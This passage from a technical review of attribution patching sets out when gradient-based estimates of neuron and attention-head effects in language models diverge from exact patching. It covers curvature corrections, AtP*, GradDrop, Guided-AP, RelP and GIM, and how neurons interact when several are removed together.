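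*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. Replacing a single neuron's activation will rarely change a score that much, because each query and key depends on many neurons. Even large replacements may not act mainly through the attention weights. In the paper's experiments, replacing a model's whole internal state at one point kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen.

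**ReLU units in later layers.** A ReLU bends only upward, so a later unit's output is never lower than the straight-line prediction. The unit causes error only if it switches on or off along the path. The exact effect is then above the estimate if the unit raises the metric and below it if the unit lowers the metric. The removed neuron's own ReLU doesn't matter because the gate acts on its output. Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after the nonlinearity for this reason, and Zhang and Wang found little error to correct for such neurons.

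**Normalization layers.** These layers divide a vector of activations by its overall size, so removing one contribution enlarges all the others. Suppose a neuron adds a vector of length c at a right angle to the rest of the signal, which has length r, and the metric depends only on the neuron's own direction. The normalized contribution is c/√(r² + c²), and differentiating with respect to the gate gives

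estimate ÷ exact effect = r²/(r² + c²).

The estimate is 99% of the exact effect when c is a tenth of r, but only half when c equals r. Single neurons usually make small contributions, so this error matters more for whole layers.

Nanda suggested holding the normalization denominator constant during the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues analyzed this in a simplified model that only normalizes. Holding the denominator constant removes the error when the replacement vector has the same length as the original but a different direction. If the replacement only shortens the vector, however, the ordinary gradient is exactly right and the constant denominator introduces an error. They conclude that the modification generally doesn't help when the change is small compared with the full signal, as it is for almost all the neurons and attention vectors they studied.

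**Distance to the baseline.** All these errors grow with the size of the change. Setting neuron 1 of the running example to its mean of 0.9 gives an error of 0.0024, or 13% of the exact effect. Setting it to zero changes the activation ten times as much and gives an error of 0.534, or 77% of the exact effect. The estimate's accuracy can therefore depend as much on the baseline as on the network.

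### When the ranking survives

Two neurons are certain to have the same order by estimate as by exact effect if the gap between their estimates is larger than the sum of the sizes of their errors. Together, the errors are then too small to reverse the order. The same condition works for rankings by absolute value if the gap is measured between the absolute values of the estimates.

With mean baselines, the estimates for neurons 1 and 3 are 0.0156 and 0.0417 in size. The gap of 0.0261 exceeds their combined error of 0.0150, so their order must be correct. With zero baselines, the estimates for neurons 2 and 3 differ by only 0.005, well below their combined error of 0.130, and their order is wrong.

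The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With zero baselines, the errors for neurons 1 and 2 add up to 0.623, eight times the gap between their estimates, yet their order is still correct. Only the difference between two neurons' errors can reverse their order in a signed ranking, so an error that all neurons share does not change the order.

If each error is at most a fraction ε of its estimate, the estimates rank two neurons correctly by size of effect whenever the larger estimate is more than (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the smaller. For errors of up to 20%, this ratio is 1.5. Even rough estimates can therefore identify a few neurons with much larger effects than the others, but they may put neurons with similar effects in almost any order.

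### From early tests to recent models

The first-order estimate did poorly in its best-known early test. In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for the connections in a small attention-only model that completes documentation for Python functions. The estimates explained 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects.

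The slope alone doesn't support this conclusion. In a simple regression, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. A correlation of 0.52 and a slope of 0.531 imply that the estimated and exact effects had almost the same spread, so the shallow slope mainly reflects scatter. The evidence of overestimation is better for the outliers. When Syed and colleagues moved these connections gradually from their original to their contrasting values, the metric followed a curve that bent downward, so the tangent at the start gave too high an estimate. Replacing the most extreme connection improved the metric slightly, but the estimate greatly exaggerated the improvement.

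Despite the weak correlation, the estimates were good at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Over three tasks, they did better overall than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patching. Recovering a known circuit requires only separating its connections from the rest, so the order within either group doesn't matter. The comparison also treated the hand-found circuits as correct, though they can be incomplete.

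The estimate can be much less accurate for larger components. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with exact patching in eight language models on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts. For the outputs of whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation between the two methods was 0.006. The paper refers to Nanda's explanation for similar failures in GPT-2 Small, which is that large activations pass through normalization layers and the first MLP block acts almost as an extension of the token embeddings. Patching a whole block changes thousands of neurons at once, so this result is weak evidence about neurons patched one at a time.

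More recent tests on single neurons found much smaller errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched all 14,336 MLP neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, one at a time, and measured the effect on the difference between two logits. On 30 groups of prompts per task, the estimate's absolute errors added up to 1.5% of the total absolute effect for completing names, 1.8% for completing facts and 1.4% for choosing verb forms. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the figure was below 2% for four of the six combinations of model and task. Exactly measuring the 16 neurons with the largest estimates brought the other two below 2%.

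These percentages don't guarantee a correct ranking, because neurons with large effects dominate the total. A neuron with a tiny effect can have a large relative error without changing the percentage much. On a given prompt, the errors of many neurons tend to have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer shared a sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. The closer such errors are in size, the less they change a signed ranking.

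Zhang and Wang report much larger errors for the components with the largest effects, mainly attention heads. They took the five components with the largest exact effects on each prompt and divided the average error by the full range of exact effects. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Completing names | Choosing a later year | Completing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1 | 44.1 | – |
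| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | – | 41.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 7.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8 |

The errors don't grow steadily with model size. They depend more on the task, and fact completion has the largest error in every model tested on it. For facts and years, Zhang and Wang replaced one token with a random one, while for names they only swapped one name for another. The random tokens may have caused larger changes in activation, though that wouldn't explain the low error for years in Gemma-2-2B.

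These errors are not directly comparable with the 1.4% to 1.8% for neurons in Gemma-2-9B. They cover only the components with the largest effects, the metric is a log-probability instead of a difference between logits, and an attention head is much larger than a neuron. All three differences should make these errors larger.

The estimates could rank components well even when their errors were large. Zhang and Wang measured the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts, so about 68% and 86% of pairs were in the correct order. In the setting with the higher value, the error for the top five components was 52%. In GPT-2, the estimates found 19 of the 20 attention heads with the largest effects on completing names. But the head with the 7th-largest exact effect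 ranked 27th by estimate, because its estimate was 4.4 times too small.

### Important neurons that the estimate misses

When researchers use the estimates to pick candidates for exact patching, they never check a neuron whose estimate is too small. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for units with large effects but low estimates in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked MLP neurons in one list and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in another, counting each unit once per token. They found two main causes of missed units, saturated attention and cancellation, and their method AtP* adds a fix for each.

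The fix for saturated attention recalculates the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. It therefore computes the softmax exactly and approximates only the rest of the network linearly. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes. The fix removed most of the misses among attention units in Pythia-12B on a prompt about which country a city is in.

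Cancellation occurs when a neuron affects the output through several routes whose effects have opposite signs. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its effect through one later layer is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the second effect is −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, so a 10% error on one route makes the estimated total ten times too small.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer with the opposing effect gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10. It matches the exact effect here only by chance, since GradDrop is meant to stop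 such neurons from ranking too low, not to estimate their effects.

In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three worst misses among neurons. If cancellation between direct and indirect effects was the cause, their direct effects should be much larger than their total effects. The ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its miss must have another explanation, such as cancellation between two indirect routes.

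Cancellation often depends on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the benefit of GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* method for single pairs of prompts, but plain attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many pairs. Missed units were a small minority. Even on a pair of unrelated random texts, attribution patching was only somewhat less effective than on carefully matched prompts. On the name task, it was notably less accurate when the researchers restored activations from the original prompt in a run on the contrasting one than when they did the reverse, and they had no explanation for this. The two directions use gradients from opposite ends of the path, so their errors needn't be similar.

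Both fixes can still miss important units, so Kramár and colleagues also devised a statistical check. They patch random subsets of units together, including each unit with a probability of, for example, 1%. For each unit, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If the units' effects add up, the difference between these averages is an unbiased estimate of the unit's own effect. A t-test on each unit outside the top 1,024 gives an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. Interactions between units bias the result, but a low inclusion probability keeps this bias small.

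The study measured how well the estimates rank units and how much computation it takes to find the most important ones. It did not test whether the estimates match the sizes of the effects.

### A failure in a robot-control model

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) show that the accuracy of the first-order estimate can differ sharply between two models built for the same purpose. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. After altering the instructions in five ways, for example by replacing a noun with a synonym, reversing a direction such as "left", or deleting the text, they restored the original output of one attention layer at a time in the part of the model that generates movements. They measured the squared error of the predicted movement.

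| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

In GR00T N1.7, the estimates were in almost the same order as the exact effects, but in π0.5 neither the Spearman nor the Pearson correlation was statistically significant. Reversed directions caused some of the worst errors. In four layers of π0.5, the estimated effects were close to zero or slightly positive, but exact patching gave clearly negative ones. Without the reversed directions, the Spearman correlation rose to 0.251, which was still not significant, and the Pearson correlation hardly changed.

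The wrong signs in these four layers must come from the network's nonlinear response to the patch, not from the curvature of the metric. If a patch changes the predicted movement by Δ, the squared error changes by a term linear in Δ plus |Δ|². The first-order estimate omits |Δ|², which is never negative, so this omission alone would put the exact effect above the estimate. In these layers, the exact effect was below the estimate. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect.

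Many of the other estimates for π0.5 were too small, especially in early layers, where the change passes through more nonlinear operations before it reaches the output. The study doesn't establish why GR00T N1.7 is so much closer to linear, since the two models differ in many ways. It patched the outputs of whole attention layers, so the estimates might be more accurate for single neurons in π0.5.

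## Detecting and correcting first-order errors

The largest term missing from the first-order estimate is usually the curvature term, so the most direct correction is to compute and add it. Other methods measure the exact effect of removing a few components and use the errors to correct the other estimates, or change the rules of the backward pass. Some of these corrections take longer than exact measurement, and some estimate something other than the effect of removing one component.

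### Adding the curvature term

With a baseline b_i, the second-order estimate of the effect of deactivating neuron i is

(b_i − a_i) · ∂L/∂a_i + ½(b_i − a_i)² · ∂²L/∂a_i².

An attention head outputs a vector, so it has a second derivative for every pair of values in that vector. Together these form the Hessian matrix H, and the curvature term becomes ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the vector of changes. A head with 128 values has 16,384 second derivatives. Zhang and Wang avoid computing them individually by using a Hessian-vector product, which takes two backward passes.

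The first backward pass gives the gradient g, and the software records how it computed g. The dot product g·δ is a single number, which the second backward pass differentiates with respect to the activations. Since δ is constant, the result is Hδ, whose entry i is Σ_j H_ij·δ_j. Taking the dot product of δ with Hδ gives δᵀHδ.

The correction leaves the remaining error described in the previous section, which is at most C|δ|³/6 if C bounds how fast the curvature changes. This error can still be large when the activation changes a lot. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into K equal parts and compute a new gradient and curvature term at the start of each. Each part has length |δ|/K, so its error is at most C|δ|³/(6K³). The K errors add up to at most C|δ|³/(6K²), so doubling the number of parts divides the bound by four.

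The table shows the estimated effects for the running example.

| Neuron | First-order | Corrected, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.157 | +0.379 | +0.609 | +0.678 | +0.691 |
| 2 | +0.078 | +0.134 | +0.158 | +0.165 | +0.167 |
| 3 | −0.083 | −0.020 | −0.038 | −0.042 | −0.043 |

One step restores the true order, although the estimate for neuron 1 is still 45% too low. With five steps, the error in that estimate falls from 0.312 to 0.012, a factor of 25, as the formula predicts. A single step adds the halved Fisher values from the section on squared gradients.

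A single step can also make an estimate worse. Suppose a network has a logit of 0, and one neuron contributes −8 to it. Removing the neuron lowers the loss by 0.69. The first-order estimate is −4, and the curvature term adds 8, so the corrected estimate is +4, which has the wrong sign and a larger error. This happens because a single step treats the curvature as constant, but the curvature is high at the starting point and almost disappears as the logit rises. With five steps, the estimate is −0.59.

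### Gains by component type

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the median component's error with one correction step, as a percentage of the corresponding estimate or effect. Each range covers two to four models.

| Component | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% | 72–90% |
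| Neurons before the nonlinearity | 32.8–35.4% | 11.7–15.6% | 56–67% |
| Neurons after the nonlinearity | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% | 2–7% |
| Residual stream | 42.1–45.4% | 13.6–14.2% | 66–70% |

The third row is the relevant one for ranking neurons by their activations, and the correction adds little there.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the first-order error to the response of the rest of the network, and little to the nonlinearity at the patched component. For neurons patched before the nonlinearity f, they compared the second derivative of the whole network's metric with f″. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. When they used ½f″(z)δ² as the correction, where z is the neuron's value before the nonlinearity, the error exceeded 750%.

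This comparison isn't entirely fair to local curvature. By the chain rule,

∂²L/∂z² = f″(z) · ∂L/∂a + f′(z)² · ∂²L/∂a²,

so the local contribution is f″(z) times ∂L/∂a, and the correction they tested omits the second factor. Their error figures also point the other way for these neurons. In Pythia-410M, changing z has the same exact effect as changing the activation to the matching value, since the later layers receive the same number. Yet the median error was 35.2% before the nonlinearity and 4.3% after it. Most of the error before the nonlinearity therefore seems to come from the nonlinearity itself. For attention heads and for neurons after the nonlinearity, the later layers and the metric are the only possible sources.

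The gains were less consistent for the attention heads with the largest effects. The next table adds corrected estimates to the earlier comparison of percentage errors for these heads. Integrated gradients varied one head at a time here, and its ten steps take as many backward passes as five correction steps.

| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
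|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

In Pythia-410M, a single step of the curvature correction more than doubled the error on the name task. Zhang and Wang explain that the change in activation was too large for a single expansion. Dividing the change into five steps brought the error below its original level. Across nine combinations of model and task, five steps of the curvature correction did better than ten steps of integrated gradients on two and were statistically tied with them on seven.

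The remaining errors are puzzling because both methods follow a single head from its original to its replacement value, so both should converge to the exact effect. But both had an error of about 41% on facts in Gemma-2-2B. On names in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Zhang and Wang don't explain this. The metric may change very abruptly somewhere on the path, or the calculation and the exact measurement may differ in some other way.

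The correction changed the sizes of the estimates more than their order. Across six combinations of model and task, one step changed Kendall's τ by at most 0.015. The correction helped more at the top of the ranking. On the later-year task in GPT-2, the estimates identified 83.2% of the five most influential heads with five steps, up from 70.1% without correction.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag estimates that may be wrong. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

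R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |first-order estimate|).

A high score R means an unreliable estimate, despite the score's name. If R is 0.05, the curvature term would change the estimate by 5%, and if R is near 1, the term could double the estimate or cancel it. The scores for the three example neurons are 1.42, 0.71 and 0.76, so all three estimates are suspect. The true errors, divided by the same estimates, are 3.42, 1.13 and 0.49. The score correctly ranks neuron 1 as the least reliable but puts neurons 2 and 3 in the wrong order, because it doesn't account for how the curvature changes along the path.

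Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could detect errors above 50% in 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of these errors and flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors above 50%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, which is the chance that an estimate with an error above 50% scores higher than one with a smaller error. When they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects or the smallest changes in activation, the area exceeded 0.97 in every model.

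The GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th had a score of 1.32. One correction step raised its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, still below the exact effect of 0.765, and moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang propose computing the score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. They report that a threshold of 0.1 gives 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. However, the score contains δᵀHδ, the part of the correction that takes the most computation. Once the score is known, a one-step correction takes only an addition, so the reported reduction appears to leave out computing the score. The score makes more sense for choosing components for several correction steps or for exact patching.

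### Correction or exact measurement

Correcting the estimate for a single component takes one forward pass and two backward passes, roughly as much computation as five forward passes. Patching that component takes one forward pass and gives its exact effect, so correcting components one at a time is slower and less accurate than patching them.

Zhang and Wang compare their method mainly with integrated gradients. With ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. They estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days for one task, which they call infeasible. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. But exact patching needs only 1,025 forward passes per prompt. That is about a thirtieth of the computation for integrated gradients, or roughly 20 GPU-hours, and they had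 to run it to obtain the exact effects for comparison.

Their answer to the cost problem is to process all components in the same two backward passes and then read off each component's share of the result. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. The difficulty is that component i's share is

δ_i · Σ_j H_ij · δ_j,

which includes its interactions with every other component. Only the term with j = i belongs to its own removal. In the running example, the shared calculation gives corrected effects of +0.372, +0.186 and −0.198. Neuron 3 ranks above neuron 2 again, for the same reason as when integrated gradients moves the whole layer together.

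These interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. Zhang and colleagues measured both for the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the name task, and for the median head the combined interactions were 77 times as large as the head's own curvature. Giving the changes random signs and averaging over many passes makes the interactions cancel, but reducing the noise to the size of the median head's own curvature would take about 6,000 passes on one prompt, more than exact patching needs. The method is more useful when results are also averaged over prompts. With eight random passes on each of 50 prompts, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error of average effects on a fact-completion task by 46%.

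The same study timed the alternatives on Gemma-2-9B's neurons. The table shows results for the task of completing names, with errors again given as a percentage of the total absolute effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Curvature correction of 256 neurons, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
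| Curvature correction of 256 neurons, four steps | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Integrated gradients on 256 neurons, four points | 1.31% | 73.8 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. Exact patching gains speed by running many altered copies of a prompt in one batch, while the researchers ran the Hessian-vector products one at a time. In a separate timing on attention heads, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements. A better implementation might narrow this gap, but correction would still need more passes per component than exact patching.

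### Learning from a few exact measurements

An exact measurement also shows the error of the estimate it replaces. Zhang and colleagues use these errors in Guided-AP, which relies on the fact that many neurons' errors on a prompt tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and measures eight neurons from each. It then adds the median error of these 64 neurons to the estimate of every neuron it doesn't measure. The other 192 measurements go to the neurons with the largest estimates.

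They compared this with using the same running time to measure the largest estimates exactly, without any shift. The table shows the reduction in mean absolute error.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Names | Facts | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it for names in Gemma-2-9B. The median also worked better than the mean, which a few large errors can distort.

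Whether the method saves time depends on the required accuracy. The method took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the error for names in Gemma-2-9B below 1%, while exact measurements alone took 16.4 seconds. For verb forms, 32 exact measurements were enough and took a third of the time. For facts, the method missed the target, with a final error of 1.20%.

The benefit for ranking is smaller than these figures suggest. Adding the same number to all unmeasured neurons leaves their signed order unchanged. It can change their order by magnitude, or their position relative to the measured neurons, but both methods already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. Part of the gain may also come from rounding. Every exact effect is calculated by subtracting the same unmodified output, so a rounding error in that output would shift all the effects equally. Recomputing the exact effects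 with a more precise output calculation reduced the improvement from 17.4% to 10.1% for names in Gemma-2-9B, and from 17.5% to 8.2% for facts in Qwen3-32B.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn errors that recur across prompts, using the attention heads of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. On prompts about facts, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. Using the 1,600 measured effects as the averages would have given 6 to 15 times as much error as the correction. But on prompts about names, the correction raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. They had measured heads mostly on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large, and the errors there may not be typical of other prompts. Where the correction helped, they project that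 it would save more time than it takes after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter studies, they recommend using the time to make additional exact measurements.

### Changing the backward pass

Another approach keeps the single backward pass but replaces some of its derivatives. In RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among the inputs of each layer in turn. They multiply the modified gradient by the change in activation, as in attribution patching.

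RelP holds the denominator of each normalization layer constant. It also writes an activation function such as GELU as z·Φ(z) and holds Φ(z) constant, which replaces the slope at z with the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve. At z = 1, GELU has a value of 0.841 and a slope of 1.083. Setting z to zero lowers the output by 0.841, which RelP predicts exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts 1.083. If z falls only to 0.9, the output falls by 0.107, and the ordinary gradient predicts 0.108 while RelP predicts 0.084. The RelP rule is better for large changes toward zero and worse for small ones. For a ReLU, the two slopes are the same.

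When a network multiplies two values, RelP halves the gradient. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example that shows why. An input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but gradient times activation gives

3 · (4 · 15 + 5 · 12) = 360,

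because it counts the removal once through the query and once through the key. Halving gives the correct 180. But if a component affects only the query, the ordinary gradient is already right and halving it makes the estimate half as large as it should be. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed factor is too coarse for components that affect the two values unequally.

Arora and colleagues prove that halving keeps the total score the same from layer to layer. They also hold the attention weights constant, which removes all influence through queries and keys. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not hold the attention weights constant. The table gives their Pearson correlations with exact patching on the name task, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

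| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.230, 0.549 |

The improvement is largest for whole MLP blocks, but RelP was slightly worse for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. These are large components, and the next section covers RelP's results on neurons. None of RelP's rules changes the curvature of the metric, so it would give the same estimates as gradient times activation in the running example.

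### Joint effects and single effects

Edin and colleagues designed their own method, GIM, to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. Their main concern is attention. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.495 to each of two positions with the same content and 0.01 to a third with different content. Lowering the attention score of one of the first two positions hardly changes the output, because the other takes over most of its weight. Lowering both scores would change it a lot. If s_j is the weight on position j and g_j is the derivative of the metric with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to the score is

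s_j · Σ_k s_k · (g_j − g_k).

The two matching positions have the same g, so only the third contributes, and its weight is tiny. GIM recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass, which makes them more equal. The third weight rises to 0.066, so the derivative is no longer close to zero. GIM also holds normalization denominators constant and halves gradients at products.

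This improved the search for circuits. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM averaged 2.13, EAP-IG 1.56 and edge attribution patching 0.93 on a measure of how much of a model's performance circuits of different sizes recover. On a second measure, which ranks connections by absolute score, GIM and EAP-IG did about equally well. Tests on input words suggest that the temperature change matters less than the other two. On one question-answering task, removing the words GIM ranked most important had an effect of 0.59. The effect fell to 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without constant denominators and 0.09 without halving.

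For single attention heads, GIM often does worse than the unmodified gradient. Zhang and Wang found that GIM had a significantly larger error on the five most influential heads in 12 of 13 comparisons. On names in GPT-2, GIM raised the error from 18.1% to 54.7%. On facts in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM's scores identified 24% of the top five heads, compared with 46% for the unmodified gradient. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median head's error from 4.4% to 2.6%, but that test gives less weight to the heads with large effects.

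A method that is more accurate for single components is therefore not always better at finding circuits. The five-step correction was far more accurate than GIM for single heads, but GIM's published circuit scores were as high or higher on the six benchmark combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tested. Edin and colleagues agree that the right choice depends on which change the user wants to predict. An estimate of the joint effect is appropriate if several attention scores will change together. But if the aim is to rank neurons by the effect of switching each one off alone, GIM can give a high score to a neuron even though the rest of the network would largely compensate for its removal.

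## How the rankings compare when neurons are removed

Most scores estimate the effect of removing one neuron while all the others stay on. But pruning removes thousands of neurons, and a circuit search often ends with all but a few hundred switched off. Even a ranking based on the exact effect of removing each neuron alone can therefore be a poor guide to which neurons to remove together.

### Why single effects don't add up

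In the three-neuron network, removing neurons 2 and 3 together moves the logit from 2.9 to 3, so the loss falls by 0.0050. Their exact single effects, +0.1669 and −0.0425, add up to a rise of 0.124. The first-order estimates add up to −0.0052, very close to the actual change, although each individual estimate is wrong by a factor of about two.

| Neurons removed | Sum of first-order estimates | Sum of exact single effects | Exact joint effect |
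|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | −0.005 | +0.124 | −0.005 |
| 1 and 3 | +0.073 | +0.648 | +0.148 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.235 | +0.858 | +1.730 |

The estimates work for neurons 2 and 3 because their contributions to the logit, 1.5 and −1.6, nearly cancel. Removing both hardly changes the logit, and the loss is almost linear over such a small change. Removing neurons 1 and 2 lowers the logit to −1.6, where the loss is much steeper. The first-order sum is less than a seventh of the joint effect, and the sum of the exact single effects is half of it.

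The interaction between two neurons is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. To second order, it equals the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂m_i∂m_j, which in this network is p(1 − p)·w_i·w_j, where w_i and w_j are the output weights. For neurons 2 and 3 this gives 0.0494 × 1.5 × (−1.6) = −0.119, close to the true interaction of −0.129. Two neurons that push the logit in the same direction have a positive interaction, so each becomes more important when the other is gone. A ranking can't represent this because it gives each neuron only one number. The 458,752 MLP neurons of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model form about 105 billion pairs.

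### Redundant neurons

Interactions do the most harm when two neurons are redundant. Suppose a network outputs min(A + B, 1) + C, with activations A = B = 0.9 and C = 0.3. The output is 1.3, and with only one of A and B active, the first term would still be 0.9 instead of 1.

| Neuron | Exact single effect | First-order estimate | Integrated gradients, all moving | Exact effect once A is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
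| A | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | – |
| B | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

If two neurons must be removed, ranking by either the exact single effects or the first-order estimates selects A and B, and removing them lowers the output by 1. Removing A and C would lower it by only 0.4. Integrated gradients with the whole layer moving from zero gives the better pair, because the path starts with both A and B off and the output responds to them for the first five ninths of the path. Moving neurons together helps here, although it distorted the single effects of neurons 2 and 3 in the earlier example.

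Language models contain redundant neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, spread over six layers, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", setting all six to zero changed the next-token probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Setting six random neurons to zero usually had almost no effect.

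They then tried every subset of the six on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers switched off.

| Neurons switched off, of the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest of the six. It keeps the divergence down to 0.68 when the other five are off, yet removing it alone makes almost no difference. Single removals in this setting make all six neurons look unimportant. Other groups are much less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

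Adding up individual neurons' scores also becomes less reliable as the group grows. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. For each target neuron, they listed the 50 image patches that activated it most. They then removed random groups of neurons from the previous layer and counted how many of the 50 patches dropped off the list. When they removed only one neuron, its integrated gradients score had a correlation above 0.6 with this count in every layer, and close to 1 in some layers of ResNet-50. The correlation declined as the groups grew to 50 neurons. Interactions between neurons may not be the only cause, because Cao and colleagues added up absolute scores, which ignore cancellation between neurons. They also measured the effect on a target neuron, not on the loss.

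### Scoring again after each removal

The usual remedy is to remove one or a few neurons, recompute the scores for the rest and repeat. In the example with A, B and C, this works after one round. Once A is removed, the exact effect of removing B and its first-order estimate are both −0.9, so the next neuron to remove is C.

Re-scoring accounts for neurons already removed, but not for later removals. If one neuron adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both would leave the logit unchanged. But each looks very important by itself, so a procedure that removes one neuron at a time keeps both.

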